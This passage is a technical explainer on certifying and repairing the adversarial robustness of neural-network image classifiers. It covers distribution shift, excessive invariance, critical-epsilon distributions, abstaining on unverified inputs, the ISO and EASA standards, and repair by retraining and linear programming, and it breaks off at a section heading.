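Hoeffding's inequality gives no guarantee once the new images come from a different source. For example, in a coloured version of MNIST, most training digits of a given class have the same colour, so a classifier can learn to rely on colour. The link between colour and class is different in the test data. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) reports that a smoothed classifier's accuracy and average certified radius both fell sharply on the test digits.

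Weather can have a similar effect. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) tested three kinds of smoothed classifier on CIFAR-10 images with 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity. It measured the average certified radius, counting the radius as zero for misclassified images. The average fell by up to 54% for fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast. The classifiers performed much better on fine-grained corruptions such as pixel noise, which resembles the noise used in their training.

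Other robust models stayed accurate on the corrupted images, so the images were not simply too hard. Sun and colleagues improved the results by training on images with a wider range of distortions, so part of the weakness lies in the training. Each certificate for a foggy image was as valid as one for a clear image, but the certified accuracy on clear images did not predict how many foggy images would receive a certificate.

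A guarantee for a new source of inputs requires an assumption about how much it can differ from the old one. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds the loss of accuracy when the new source is within a stated Wasserstein distance of the old one. This distance is roughly the average amount by which inputs must change to turn one source into the other. If a developer cannot put an upper limit on this distance in advance, the theorem gives no useful bound.

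### Changes outside the ball

Many changes that hardly affect what a person sees are far outside the usual norm balls. The table gives the distances for three simple changes to a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each.

| Change | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten every pixel by 10% of the range | 0.10 | 5.5 |
| Put a black 5 × 5 patch on a white area | 1 | 8.7 |
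| Move a vertical black-and-white edge by one pixel | 1 | 9.8 |
| Common certified radius, for comparison | 0.03 | 0.5 |

Rotating or blurring a picture with sharp edges changes some pixels by a large fraction of their range. Enlarging the ball to include such changes would not help, because it would also include pictures of other objects.

Some of these changes can be verified over a range of their own. Mangal and colleagues describe how researchers treat the angle of a rotation as the input and let it vary within a fixed range, such as −10 to 10 degrees. Each pixel is then a function of the angle, and the verifier checks all angles in the range. The same approach works for other transformations that a few numbers can describe, but the developer has to think of the transformation in advance.

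Mangal and colleagues call norm-ball robustness the bedrock for other kinds, partly because of this reuse of methods and partly because some studies found that it also improves resistance to other changes. The evidence for that improvement is mixed. Sun and colleagues' classifiers were certified for ℓ2 balls but still did badly on foggy images. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) cites work in which robustness to one kind of small perturbation reduced robustness to another.

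### When the true class changes inside the ball

A large ball can contain images that belong to another class. At ε = 0.4 on MNIST, a black background pixel can rise from 0 to 0.4 and a white stroke can fade from 1 to 0.6. These changes can weaken one stroke and draw another, turning one digit into a different one. At ε = 0.5, every ball contains the same uniform grey image, so a classifier that is robust at two images must assign them the same class, even if one shows a 3 and the other a 5.

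Tramèr and colleagues call a network excessively invariant if it keeps its prediction even when the input's true class has changed. To find such cases, they matched each MNIST test digit with the most similar training image of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations. They then changed the digit towards that image within the permitted radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people classified the altered digits, mixed with unmodified ones. A digit's class counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new one.

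At ε = 0.4, the automated method changed the class of 37% of the digits, and the manual edits changed 88%. Tramèr and colleagues then tested a published network with a certified accuracy of 87% at this radius. It gave the original label for 96% of the 100 automated images, but its label matched the people's for only 63%. On the manual edits, its label matched theirs for 12%. The proof behind the 87% was correct, but it used the original image's label as the correct one for every perturbed image.

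Undefended networks agreed with people more often. One agreed on 51% of the automatically generated images at ε = 0.4 whose class had changed. Binary-ABS, a robust design with an empirical robust accuracy of 60% at this radius, agreed on 8%. Even networks trained for robustness at radii below 0.1 did worse on these images than the undefended network.

Changing the radius cannot fully solve this problem. Let ε* be the distance from a picture to the nearest picture of another class. Some harmless changes, such as a shift, move the picture further than ε*, so a network that is robust only up to ε* may misclassify the result. But a network that is robust beyond ε* misclassifies the nearby picture of the other class. Avoiding this conflict requires a distance measure that always places pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that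 building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, since it would let one classify any picture by its nearest labelled neighbour.

MNIST is an extreme case, because researchers use much larger radii for it than for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite one study in which a perturbation of 16/255 made a photograph of a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and another in which 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. Both perturbations are well above the common radius of 8/255.

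### Counterexamples that are not real errors

The opposite mistake can occur at small radii, when a verifier reports a counterexample even though the network's new answer is reasonable. A sloppy digit may look like both a 0 and a 6, and a network that switches from one to the other has not clearly failed. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how often this happens.

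Asking experts about thousands of images would take too long, so Afzal and colleagues used an ensemble of other classifiers, nine for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10. They accepted any class that about 30% of the ensemble chose. They ran α,β-CROWN on three networks for each dataset, with 1,000 images. The radii were 0.03 and 0.05 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10. They counted a counterexample as a false positive if the ensemble accepted the network's answer for it.

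Their headline rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10 match only the first network for each dataset at a radius of 0.03. The counts over all the networks and radii they tested give 5.7% and 3.4%.

The ensemble was a weak substitute for human judgement. Afzal and colleagues checked the counterexamples for the first network by hand, and their counts imply that 79 of the 695 MNIST counterexamples (11.4%) were false positives. The ensemble had identified only 35 of these 79 and had wrongly flagged 13 others, probably in part because its members are also neural networks and can share the tested network's weaknesses. For CIFAR-10, at a radius close to 8/255, the manual check gives a false-positive rate of only 5.7%, which suggests that the ordinary check is reasonable for photographs at this radius.

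Afzal and colleagues also changed the property to let the network return any class the ensemble accepted for the original image. For the first MNIST network at a radius of 0.03, this raised the number of images with a proof only from 294 to 307, so ambiguous digits explain little of this network's fragility.

### Robustness at every input

No classifier that predicts more than one class can be locally robust everywhere. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove this in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* by drawing a line between two inputs that the classifier assigns to different classes. The prediction must change somewhere along the line, and any ball around that point, however small, contains inputs with different predictions. The same holds for digital images, where brightness changes in fixed steps, if the radius is at least one step.

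One example is a classifier with a single input x, trained on five numbers. It returns class 1 when x is at least about 0.6946 and class 0 otherwise. At x = 1, it is robust within a radius of 0.3. At x = 0.7, one of the training points, it is robust only within a radius of about 0.0054. At the boundary, it is not robust for any positive radius.

Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that any classifier declared locally robust is not robust, and that positive results in the verification competition must be wrong. This does not follow, because a proof at x = 1 with radius 0.3 covers only the numbers from 0.7 to 1.3, and the prediction is constant there. Their result does rule out the claim that a classifier is robust at every possible input, which no number of successful checks at test points could establish. They also consider restricting the claim to likely inputs, but object that developers must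 estimate from limited data which inputs are likely, and that unlikely inputs can still occur.

A workable global definition lets the classifier abstain near the boundary. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) calls a classifier globally robust at ε if any two inputs within distance ε of each other get the same class, or at least one gets no answer. In the one-input example, suppose the classifier abstains within 0.05 of the boundary, from about 0.645 to 0.745. Any two inputs that get different classes are then more than 0.1 apart, so the classifier is globally robust at 0.1, but it gives no answer for the training point 0.7.

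Leino and colleagues build abstention into the network as an extra output. Let j be the predicted class, yᵢ the score of class i, and Kᵢ a Lipschitz constant for that score. The extra output is

y⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [ yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε ].

The network has an extra output, which is the highest rival score after adding to each rival the most it could gain on the predicted class within distance ε. The network answers only if the predicted class scores higher than this output, and otherwise abstains. Suppose the predicted class scores 4 and its only rival scores 1, both with a Lipschitz constant of 10. At ε = 0.1 the rival can gain at most 2, so the extra output is 3 and the network answers. At ε = 0.2 the extra output is 5, and the network abstains. Every answer is locally robust at radius ε, and any two inputs with different answers are more than 2ε apart.

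Other definitions limit the claim in other ways. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) requires robustness only where the network's confidence in its class exceeds a threshold, and searches for the lowest threshold above which the network is robust. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) makes the classifier abstain outside a region where an analysis has shown it to be stable. None of these definitions requires correct answers. For example, a classifier that always abstains satisfies Leino and colleagues' definition at every radius.

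### The dispute over what certificates are worth

Mangal and colleagues, who include all three designers of the abstaining network, argue that certification offers a way out of the cycle of attack and defence. A better attack can lower a defence's empirical robust accuracy, as happened to the defence with dummy outputs, but a correct certificate holds against every attack within the ball, including future ones. This argument holds for perturbations within the certified norm and radius, but an attacker can restart the cycle with a larger or different kind of change.

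They also describe norm-ball robustness as a minimum requirement. A classifier that changes its answer after an invisible perturbation is unsafe where attackers can alter the input, however good it is otherwise. Failures under rotation or fog do not refute this, because a minimum requirement need not be sufficient. Excessive invariance is a more serious objection. If pictures inside the ball belong to different classes, a network can meet the requirement at that radius only by misclassifying some of them.

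They answer that objection by assuming that inputs of different true classes lie at least 2ε apart and that the true class is constant within ε of every natural input. They support the separation with measurements on standard datasets, and argue that it makes the constant true class feasible. The MNIST experiment shows that the images in a dataset can be well separated without the true class being constant around each one. Its neat, centred digits are far from one another, but people still recognise other digits in the space between them. A developer can measure the distances between images in a dataset, but finding where the true class changes requires human judgement. The assumption is plausible at 8/255 on photographs and false at 0.4 on MNIST.

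Much of the remaining disagreement is about users. Cullen and colleagues warn of "security theater", where people who hear the word "guarantee" may drop other precautions. They acknowledge the view that partial protection is still an improvement, but think false confidence is likely enough to outweigh it. The theorems of Mangal and colleagues cannot settle this, because it is a prediction about how people behave. Cullen and colleagues do not test the prediction, but they call for research on how the way certificates are presented affects users' expectations.

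## Why does checking a model not make it more robust?

A verifier checks a network without changing its weights, so a perturbed image that fooled the network before the check still fools it afterward. A developer can nevertheless use the results to make the system around the network safer, for example by withholding answers that the verifier has not proved robust. This takes computing time and leaves some inputs without an answer.

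### What each verdict changes

Proving that a network is robust tells people more about the network but doesn't change it. The toy network from the section on how verifiers work has the margin 0.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its lowest margin within 0.2 of the input (0, 0) is 0.1. It would still be 0.1 if nobody had used branch and bound to prove the margin positive.

A counterexample identifies one input where the network fails, but not the other failing inputs or which weights to change. At radius 0.3, a verifier could return the point (0.3, 0), where the margin is −0.1, but the margin is negative in about 9% of the square. Changing the weight on the second ReLU from −1 to −0.5 raises the margin at (0.3, 0) to 0.05, but the margin at (0.3, 0.3) is still −0.1. Raising the constant from 0.5 to 0.7 instead makes the whole square robust, but it also changes the class of (0.32, 0),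 an input outside the square. If the network classified that input correctly before, it now misclassifies it. Repair methods, the subject of the next section, look for changes without such side effects.

The same holds for real images. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard-camera picture of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after one pixel is changed to green. Correcting the answer for this picture would not prevent the same error in another.

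An "undecided" verdict may not indicate a fault in the network. Kwiatkowska and Zhang note that when a verifier relies on approximations, a failed proof allows no conclusion. More robust networks can even produce more undecided checks, so a developer who reads "undecided" as "fragile" may choose the worse network. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) retrained a small MNIST network on attacked images. The largest perturbation it could provably withstand rose from an average of about 0.03 to 0.17, and its accuracy rose from 76% to 91%, but 69 times as many checks ran out of time.

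### The critical ε of an input

A check at one radius shows whether an input passes, but not by how much. Bosman and colleagues therefore measured the critical ε of each input, the largest radius at which the network still classifies every perturbed version correctly:

ε*(x) = the largest ε such that every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε receives the correct class of x.

For an input that the network classifies correctly, the critical ε equals the maximal safe radius. For the toy network at (0, 0), it is 0.25. Misclassified inputs have no critical ε, so Bosman and colleagues left them out.

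A verifier checks robustness at one radius at a time, so finding the critical ε takes a search. A proof at one radius also covers every smaller radius, and a counterexample also rules out robustness at every larger one, so each proof or counterexample narrows the range. Bosman and colleagues tested radii from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, running two queries at a time with up to an hour of processor time for each. They recorded the largest radius with a proof, such as 0.003 when the verifier found a counterexample at 0.005. They did the same when queries between the largest proof and the smallest counterexample timed out, so each recorded value is a lower bound. Searches on the training images took about 12 queries on average.

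They ran this search on 12 MNIST networks from earlier verification research, none trained for robustness, using the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. Excluding misclassified images left 2,301 pairs of network and image. Time-outs and other failures widened the uncertainty for only 61 of these pairs.

### How robustness varies from image to image

Within each network, the critical ε varied widely from image to image. For one typical network, it averaged 0.067 on test images, or about 17 brightness steps, but was as low as 0.003, less than one step. Across the 12 networks, the averages ranged from 0.027 to 0.068 and the lowest values from 0.001 to 0.011.

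Because of this spread, the ranking of two networks can depend on the radius. The table compares two of the 12 networks. All figures except accuracy cover only the training images that each network classified correctly.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 99.6% | 94.1% |
| Lowest critical ε | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| Average critical ε | 0.042 | 0.073 |
| Robust at ε = 0.012 | 100% | 93% |
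| Robust at ε = 0.04 | 49% | 66% |

Network A is the better choice if perturbations stay below 0.012, a radius that many papers use, but Network B keeps its prediction on more images at 0.04. A developer who checks only one of these radii won't see that the better choice depends on the size of the perturbations.

Fragility depends partly on the image and partly on the network's weights. Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by critical ε for each network and compared the rankings. The correlation between two networks ranged from 0.18 to 0.82 on training images, with an average of 0.55, and averaged 0.39 on test images. An image that is fragile for one network is often fragile for another, but there are many exceptions. The counterexamples also differed between networks and led to different wrong classes. A verification result for one network is therefore weak evidence about another, even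 when both do the same task on the same images.

Bosman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in critical ε between training and test images for any of the networks, and suggest that the results carry over to unseen inputs. However, the average critical ε was lower on test images for ten networks and equal for the other two, with an overall drop of about 7%. Each comparison used at most 100 images of each kind, too few to detect a change of that size reliably. All the networks were also tested on the same images, which may have been slightly harder than the training images.

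### What the fitted curves can support

If the critical ε values followed a known curve, a developer could check a sample of images and estimate how many others have values below a given radius. Bosman and colleagues tested whether the values fit a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve, so most values lie close together, with a long tail of high ones. For 11 of the 12 networks, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative curves, showed no significant deviation.

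This supports a rough description of typical images, but it is much weaker evidence about the most fragile ones, which matter most for safety. One of the 11 networks had an average critical ε of 0.072 on training images, with a standard deviation of 0.038. A log-normal curve with that mean and standard deviation has a median of about 0.064 and puts fewer than one image in a million below 0.005. Yet the search recorded 0.003 for at least one of the network's 95 images. A time-out may have made that value too low. But even a real exception would hardly have affected the test, because a single image moves the cumulative curve by only about one percentage point.

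When Bosman and colleagues repeated the analysis for five networks with a larger set of 400 images, the test no longer supported a log-normal curve. They attribute this to the test being too strict for large samples of values on a grid. A simpler explanation is that the log-normal curve is only an approximation, and 400 images are enough to detect the difference.

Most of the MNIST networks trained on attacked images did not fit the curve, and neither did two ordinary convolutional networks. For CIFAR-10, the verifier often answered too few queries to produce a distribution. On one network trained on attacked images, it answered no queries for 62% of the test images, even with an hour for each query. A developer who wants to know how many images fall below a given radius therefore has to count them, because the curve is not reliable enough.

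### The same training code, different robustness

The training procedure does not determine how robust the network is either. Le and Cao's ten MNIST networks differed only in the random seed, and they were almost equally accurate because training stopped as soon as a network reached 99.4%. But the share of images with a robustness proof was 83 percentage points higher for the best network than for the worst. The table gives the average and the standard deviation over the ten networks at each radius.

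| ε | Average share proved robust | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The average certified accuracy falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 added to the radius. A network whose critical ε values were all 0.001 higher than average would therefore score about 30 points above the average at a radius of 0.007. The large spread in the table can come from differences in critical ε of around 0.001, a quarter of one brightness step on the usual scale. Le and Cao call the variance extreme, which is true of certified accuracy at one fixed radius, but the networks may have differed much less in their distance to the nearest misclassification.

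On the photographs of Mars, the curve was steeper but the spread was smaller. The average share fell from 77.3% to 48.4% between radii of 0.0003 and 0.0008, or about 58 points for every 0.001. Over that range, the standard deviation stayed between 4.9 and 6.3 points, and differences of only about 0.0001 in critical ε could produce that much spread. The standard deviation rose to 11.8 points at 0.0009. Le and Cao counted only proofs completed within five minutes, so some of the variation on both datasets may come from how hard each network was to verify.

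Chance has so much influence because ordinary training rewards correct answers on the training images but does not directly reward a larger distance to the nearest misclassification. Two networks can therefore reach the same accuracy with different distances. Running a verifier on a finished network does not change these distances, although certified training, covered in a later section, builds a calculation like the verifier's into training.

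### Choosing the best of several networks

Because networks trained from different seeds differ in robustness, a developer can also train ten, verify them all and deploy the one with the most proofs. Verification doesn't change any network's weights, but users get a more robust network than if the developer had picked one at random.

The chosen network's score overstates its robustness, though. Suppose ten networks are equally good, each provably robust on half of all images, and their results are independent. On a sample of 100 images, each score has a standard error of five percentage points, and the highest of the ten will be about 58% on average. On new images, the network with that score will average 50%. The developer should therefore verify the chosen network again on images that were not used to choose it.

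If no fresh images are available, a larger statistical deduction from the score can make up for the choice. To cover all k candidates at once, the developer replaces δ with δ/k in the earlier bound on certified accuracy, so the deduction for n images becomes

√(ln(k/δ) / 2n).

For 95% confidence with 1,000 images, the deduction grows from 3.9 percentage points for one network to 5.1 for the best of ten. With 100 images, it grows from 12.2 to 16.3 points.

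Le and Cao reject this kind of selection, arguing that it turns the random seed into a setting tuned on the test data and that a gain from a lucky seed gives little confidence that the network has learned the structure of its task. Using fresh test images, or the larger deduction, resolves the first objection. The second may be right about what the network has learned, but a proof holds for the chosen weights however the developer chose them. Selection might have gained little on the Mars photographs, but it clearly worked on their MNIST networks, where the gap of 83 points was far too large to be sampling error and the ranking hardly changed between the two halves of the images.

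### Refusing inputs without a proof

A deployed system can also run the check on each new input. The network predicts a class, and a verifier then tries to prove that the prediction is the same everywhere within ε of the input. The system returns the prediction only if the proof succeeds. If the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the system hands the decision to a person or another safety mechanism.

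This procedure doesn't need the true label because it only compares the network's predictions with one another. A proof at radius ε shows that no attack of size ε or smaller has changed the answer, but the system can still pass on errors that the network would have made without an attack.

Refusing inputs that cannot be verified lowers a system's coverage, the share of inputs that get an answer. At ε = 0.012, a system built on Network A would answer all the training images in Bosman and colleagues' sample that the network classifies correctly. At ε = 0.04, it would refuse 51% of them, and a system built on Network B would refuse 34%. Even with a perfect verifier, a system refuses half of the inputs that its network classifies correctly when the radius equals the median critical ε. Time-outs cause further refusals.

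Coverage is even lower under attack. If an image's critical ε, the distance to its nearest counterexample, is less than 2ε, an attacker can move the image by ε straight towards that counterexample. The counterexample is then within ε of the image the system receives, so no proof is possible and the system has to refuse. For Network A, 51% of the correctly classified training images have a critical ε below 0.04, so at ε = 0.02 an attacker could make the system refuse about half of them.

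Checking a narrower property can reduce the number of refusals. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, describe targeted robustness, which rules out one particular wrong class within the ball. Their example is a network that classifies a driver's reaction time as slow, medium or fast. If confusing "slow" with "fast" is the only dangerous error, the system could answer "fast" once the verifier has ruled out "slow" within the ball, even if "medium" is still possible.

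Verification can also be slow. Bosman and colleagues' queries on small MNIST networks took about 17 minutes each on average on one processor core. Newer verifiers that use a graphics processor are faster, but a check that can take minutes is too slow for a moving car. Quick linear bounds would suit more systems, but those systems would refuse some inputs that a slower method could have certified. A Lipschitz certificate needs only one pass, but the developer has to design and train the network for it.

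Refusal also helps only if the system has something safe to do next. A program that sorts scanned forms can set a doubtful one aside for a clerk. Kwiatkowska and Zhang note that the misread traffic light is potentially unsafe when there is no fallback.

### Restricting the operating range

A developer can avoid most of the computation at run time by proving robustness in advance for a set of regions and using the network only there. In one method, described by Grese and Pasareanu, a clustering program groups similar data points that have the same label. A verifier then finds a radius around each group's centre within which the network always returns the same class. They suggest using these "safe regions" as guards during operation, or to give a separate safety controller a measure of confidence in each prediction.

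In operation, the system measures the distance from the new input to each stored centre and uses the network's answer only if the input is within the verified radius of at least one centre. This takes much less computation than a new proof. For the toy network, a guard could accept only inputs within 0.2 of (0, 0). The network would still misclassify (0.3, 0), but the system would not use that answer.

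The method suits networks with few inputs, such as the collision-avoidance networks in the Reluplex experiments, where the researchers proved properties over large regions. Images are much harder to cover, because shifting a picture by even one pixel can move it far beyond most verified radii. A new photograph of a familiar object will therefore usually lie outside every stored region, and the system will reject it. Grese and Pasareanu expect regions built from groups of inputs to be larger than those around single inputs, but these may still exclude most new photographs.

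### What standards ask for

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Methodology for the use of formal methods* (ISO/IEC, 2023), covers how to select, apply and manage methods for proving robustness. It uses the same three verdicts as the research literature. It defines "stability" as the extent to which an output stays the same when the input changes. Under the standard, users can ask whether the variation stays under a given threshold, as in a check at a fixed ε, or ask for the largest domain over which the network is stable. For a norm ball, the radius of that domain is the critical ε.

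The standard requires developers to define the network's domain, the set of possible inputs, through clearly stated attributes. To prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs, they must also state a stability property. For example, a local property could be that the network still classifies a picture of a car as a car after any rotation of up to five degrees. According to the standard, such a guarantee covers only the sample tested, not other samples in the dataset. Besides verification, the standard has clauses on robustness during design, deployment and operation.

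In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which addresses the whole process of building systems that assist people or work with them. EASA asks applicants to set their own measures and acceptable levels of stability and robustness when they plan the training. The perturbations they use to test stability should represent the conditions in which the system will operate.

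The paper then addresses several sources of failure separately. Applicants should analyse how training responds to changes in the data and to other disturbances such as random initialisation, which is the variation that Le and Cao measured. Applicants should also verify that the trained model is stable under expected disturbances, such as sensor noise, across the whole operating domain, and test it in adverse conditions, including snow, fog and adversarial inputs. EASA calls formal methods promising for testing in adverse conditions but notes that they appear limited to local evaluations.

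These rules are still developing. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. According to *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), a second proposal planned for 2026 will apply the general framework to the rules of each field of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards requirements for each field (*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA lists robustness testing as one part of the evidence that a system is safe, alongside performance monitoring and a link to the aviation safety assessment.

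If verification reveals a shortcoming, the concept paper says the applicant may have to go back and correct or extend the data, or change the training settings. EASA suggests that the applicant could use a formal tool to search for adversarial inputs, add any it finds to the data, and retrain the model. EASA warns that retraining in this way may invalidate the test data, so the applicant may need a new, independent test set. Retraining also changes the network's weights, so the applicant has to repeat any robustness proofs.

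## Can a network that fails the check be repaired?

Repair methods change a trained network so that it gives the right answer on every input a developer lists, and some can guarantee this for whole regions of inputs. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside those regions, where a repair usually fixes some similar failures but breaks some previously correct answers. Repair works best for networks with few inputs, such as aircraft controllers. For images, no result described here shows that repair matches robust training on unseen inputs.

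### The repair problem

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, write repair as an optimisation problem:

minimise cost(θ) subject to s(f_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

Here θ is the network's weights and constants, and X is the region, such as a norm ball. The function s is zero or positive when the output is acceptable. For local robustness, s can be the margin, with a tie counted as a pass. The cost can be the training error or the distance between the new and old weights. A verifier checks whether a given θ meets the constraint, while repair has to find a θ that does. Each of the infinitely many inputs in the ball adds a condition.

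The toy network shows how a repair can succeed and still do harm. Give its two ReLUs a common weight w, so that

m = 0.5 − w(ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)).

The network picks the class of (0, 0) when m is positive and the other class when m is negative. In the ball of radius 0.3 around (0, 0), the two ReLUs add up to at most 0.6, so the lowest value of m is 0.5 − 0.6w. This is −0.1 in the original network, where w = 1. Setting w = 0.8 raises it to 0.02, so the network now passes the check. But suppose the input (0.31, 0), just outside the ball, belongs to the other class. Its m rises from −0.12 to 0.004, so the repair makes the network misclassify an input it had classified correctly.

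A smaller change is enough to repair the ball, since any w below 5/6 (about 0.833) works, and with w = 0.83 the input (0.31, 0) keeps its class. However, changing a weight also affects inputs far from the ball. At (−1, 1.55), even w = 0.83 raises m from −0.05 to 0.04, which changes the class.

### Generalisation and drawdown

Two measures describe what a repair does outside the inputs it targets. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, define them as follows:

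- Generalisation is the accuracy after the repair minus the accuracy before it, on inputs similar to the repaired ones.
- Drawdown is the accuracy before the repair minus the accuracy after it, on other inputs that represent what the network already did well.

One experiment tested repair on 100 digits that artificial fog had made hard for a network to classify. It measured generalisation, the accuracy gained on 9,000 other foggy digits, and drawdown, the accuracy lost on the 10,000 ordinary MNIST test digits. A lookup table that stores the 100 digits with their labels would correct all of them with zero drawdown, but its generalisation would also be zero.

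### Retraining on counterexamples

The simplest repair is to add the counterexamples to the training data and train again, as EASA suggests. Tao and colleagues point out that this does not even guarantee correct answers on the added inputs. It can also make the network worse. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, took an ACAS Xu network that violated a safety property and trained it further on points sampled from regions that contained violations. The network misclassified three of these points before the training and 181 after it.

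Retraining can produce a guaranteed repair when it is combined with a verifier. The verifier searches the region for a counterexample, and the developer changes the network until it handles every counterexample found so far. Then the verifier searches again. The loop ends only when the verifier proves the property, so the finished network is guaranteed to satisfy it if the verifier is correct.

The loop may never finish, though. Suppose the verifier returns the first counterexample it finds, which for the toy network is (0.26, 0). The smallest change that corrects this input is w = 0.96. The verifier then returns (0.28, 0), which requires w = 0.89, and then (0.29, 0), which requires w = 0.86. If each counterexample halves the remaining distance to (0.3, 0), w approaches 5/6 but never reaches it. A verifier that always returns the worst counterexample would start with an input where x₁ = 0.3,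 and the loop could end after one change.

Boetius and colleagues prove that the repair loop can run forever if it uses arbitrary counterexamples. If it uses the worst counterexample each time, they prove that it ends for linear models and single ReLU neurons, but they also show that it can run forever for ReLU networks when the input region is unbounded. They could not determine whether it always ends for a whole network and a norm ball, which is the case that matters most here.

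In Boetius and colleagues' experiments on ACAS Xu networks and an MNIST network, repair was consistently faster with a verifier that stopped at the first counterexample than with one that searched for the worst. Using the worst counterexamples often reduced the number of repair rounds, but finding them usually took longer than the time this saved. Using quick attacks to find counterexamples could save more time, and the verifier would then be needed only for the final proof.

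### The smallest change to the weights

A developer who wants to limit side effects can look for the repair that changes the weights least. Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, pose this as

minimise ‖θ′ − θ‖ subject to the correct class for each listed input,

where θ′ is the repaired set of weights. They found a way to solve it with an ordinary verifier. For a fixed input, the outputs of all layers before the changed one are constants. The changes to that layer's weights can therefore serve as the inputs of a new network. The verifier determines whether any change of size δ or less corrects the listed inputs, and repeated queries with different values of δ locate the smallest one.

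If only the last layer changes, and the size of a repair is its largest single weight change, the problem becomes a linear program. At (0.3, 0), both ReLUs of the toy network output 0.3. With changes d₁ and d₂ to their two weights, the condition is

0.5 − 0.3(1 + d₁) − 0.3(1 + d₂) ≥ 0, or d₁ + d₂ ≤ −1/3.

The smallest repair is d₁ = d₂ = −1/6, which gives w = 5/6 and repairs the whole ball. If we instead measure size by the sum of the absolute changes, d₁ = −1/3 and d₂ = 0 is an equally small repair. But this second repair leaves m at −0.1 at the corner (0.3, −0.3), so the verifier would find another counterexample.

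Goldberger and colleagues used this method inside the verifier loop on an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs. They stopped the run after several days, while the verifier was still checking the third modified network. The counterexamples lay far apart, which suggests the fault was not confined to one small area. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) extends the approach to changes in several layers.

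A small change to the weights can still cause a large change in behaviour. Goldberger and colleagues studied an MNIST network whose owner had marked it as theirs by training it to give odd labels to 100 secret images. They computed the smallest change to the last layer that would alter one of these labels. When they minimised the largest change to any one weight, nearly all of the layer's 1,500 weights changed, and accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 97% to 87% on average. When they minimised the sum of the changes, accuracy averaged 94% but was 56% in the worst case. Altering five labels at once lowered average accuracy to 59% with the first method and 86% with the second.

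### Repair by linear programming

Outside the last layer, the smallest repair is hard to find because each weight has two effects. It helps to determine which ReLUs are on, and it scales the values that pass through them. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two by keeping two copies of the network. The first copy keeps the original weights and determines which ReLUs are on. The second computes the output using those on and off states, and the repair changes one of its layers. The output for an input x then depends linearly on the changes Δ:

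N′(x) = N(x) + GₓΔ,

where Gₓ holds the rate at which each output changes with each weight. The repair is a linear program:

minimise ‖Δ‖ subject to Aₓ(N(x) + GₓΔ) ≤ bₓ for every listed x,

where Aₓ and bₓ express the required output, for instance that the correct class scores highest. The solver returns the smallest repair of the chosen layer or proves that no change to that layer of the second copy will do.

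The same method can repair a region. The lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 0, where the toy network's ReLUs switch on or off, cut the square of radius 0.3 into four triangles. These lines stay fixed during the repair because the first copy of the network never changes. On each triangle m is linear, so its lowest value is at a corner. The triangles' corners are the centre and the four corners of the square. At the centre and the two left-hand corners, m is 0.5 for every w. At the two right-hand corners it is 0.5 − 0.6w. Requiring m ≥ 0 at these five points therefore repairs the whole square.

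Sotoudeh and Thakur tested point repair on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, which they had reduced to nine classes. Before the repair, it classified 18.6% of 752 difficult but unaltered photographs correctly. The repair corrected all 752 in eight and a half minutes, with a drawdown of 5.3 percentage points for the best choice of layer. Further training also corrected all of them, but took more than an hour and had a drawdown of 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on settings.

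Further training did better than repair in a test with fog. Sotoudeh and Thakur required an MNIST network to keep its prediction along 100 straight lines, each running from a clean digit to a foggy version of it. Repairing the last layer raised accuracy on foggy test digits from 19.5% to 65.5%, a gain of 46 points, with a drawdown of 5.9 points. Further training on points sampled from the lines raised accuracy by 60 points, with a drawdown of only 3.2 points, but a higher learning rate produced a drawdown of 31.4 points. The linear program used for repair has no learning rate to tune and proves that the repair holds along every line, but this guarantee did not lead to higher accuracy on new images.

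### Keeping the original architecture

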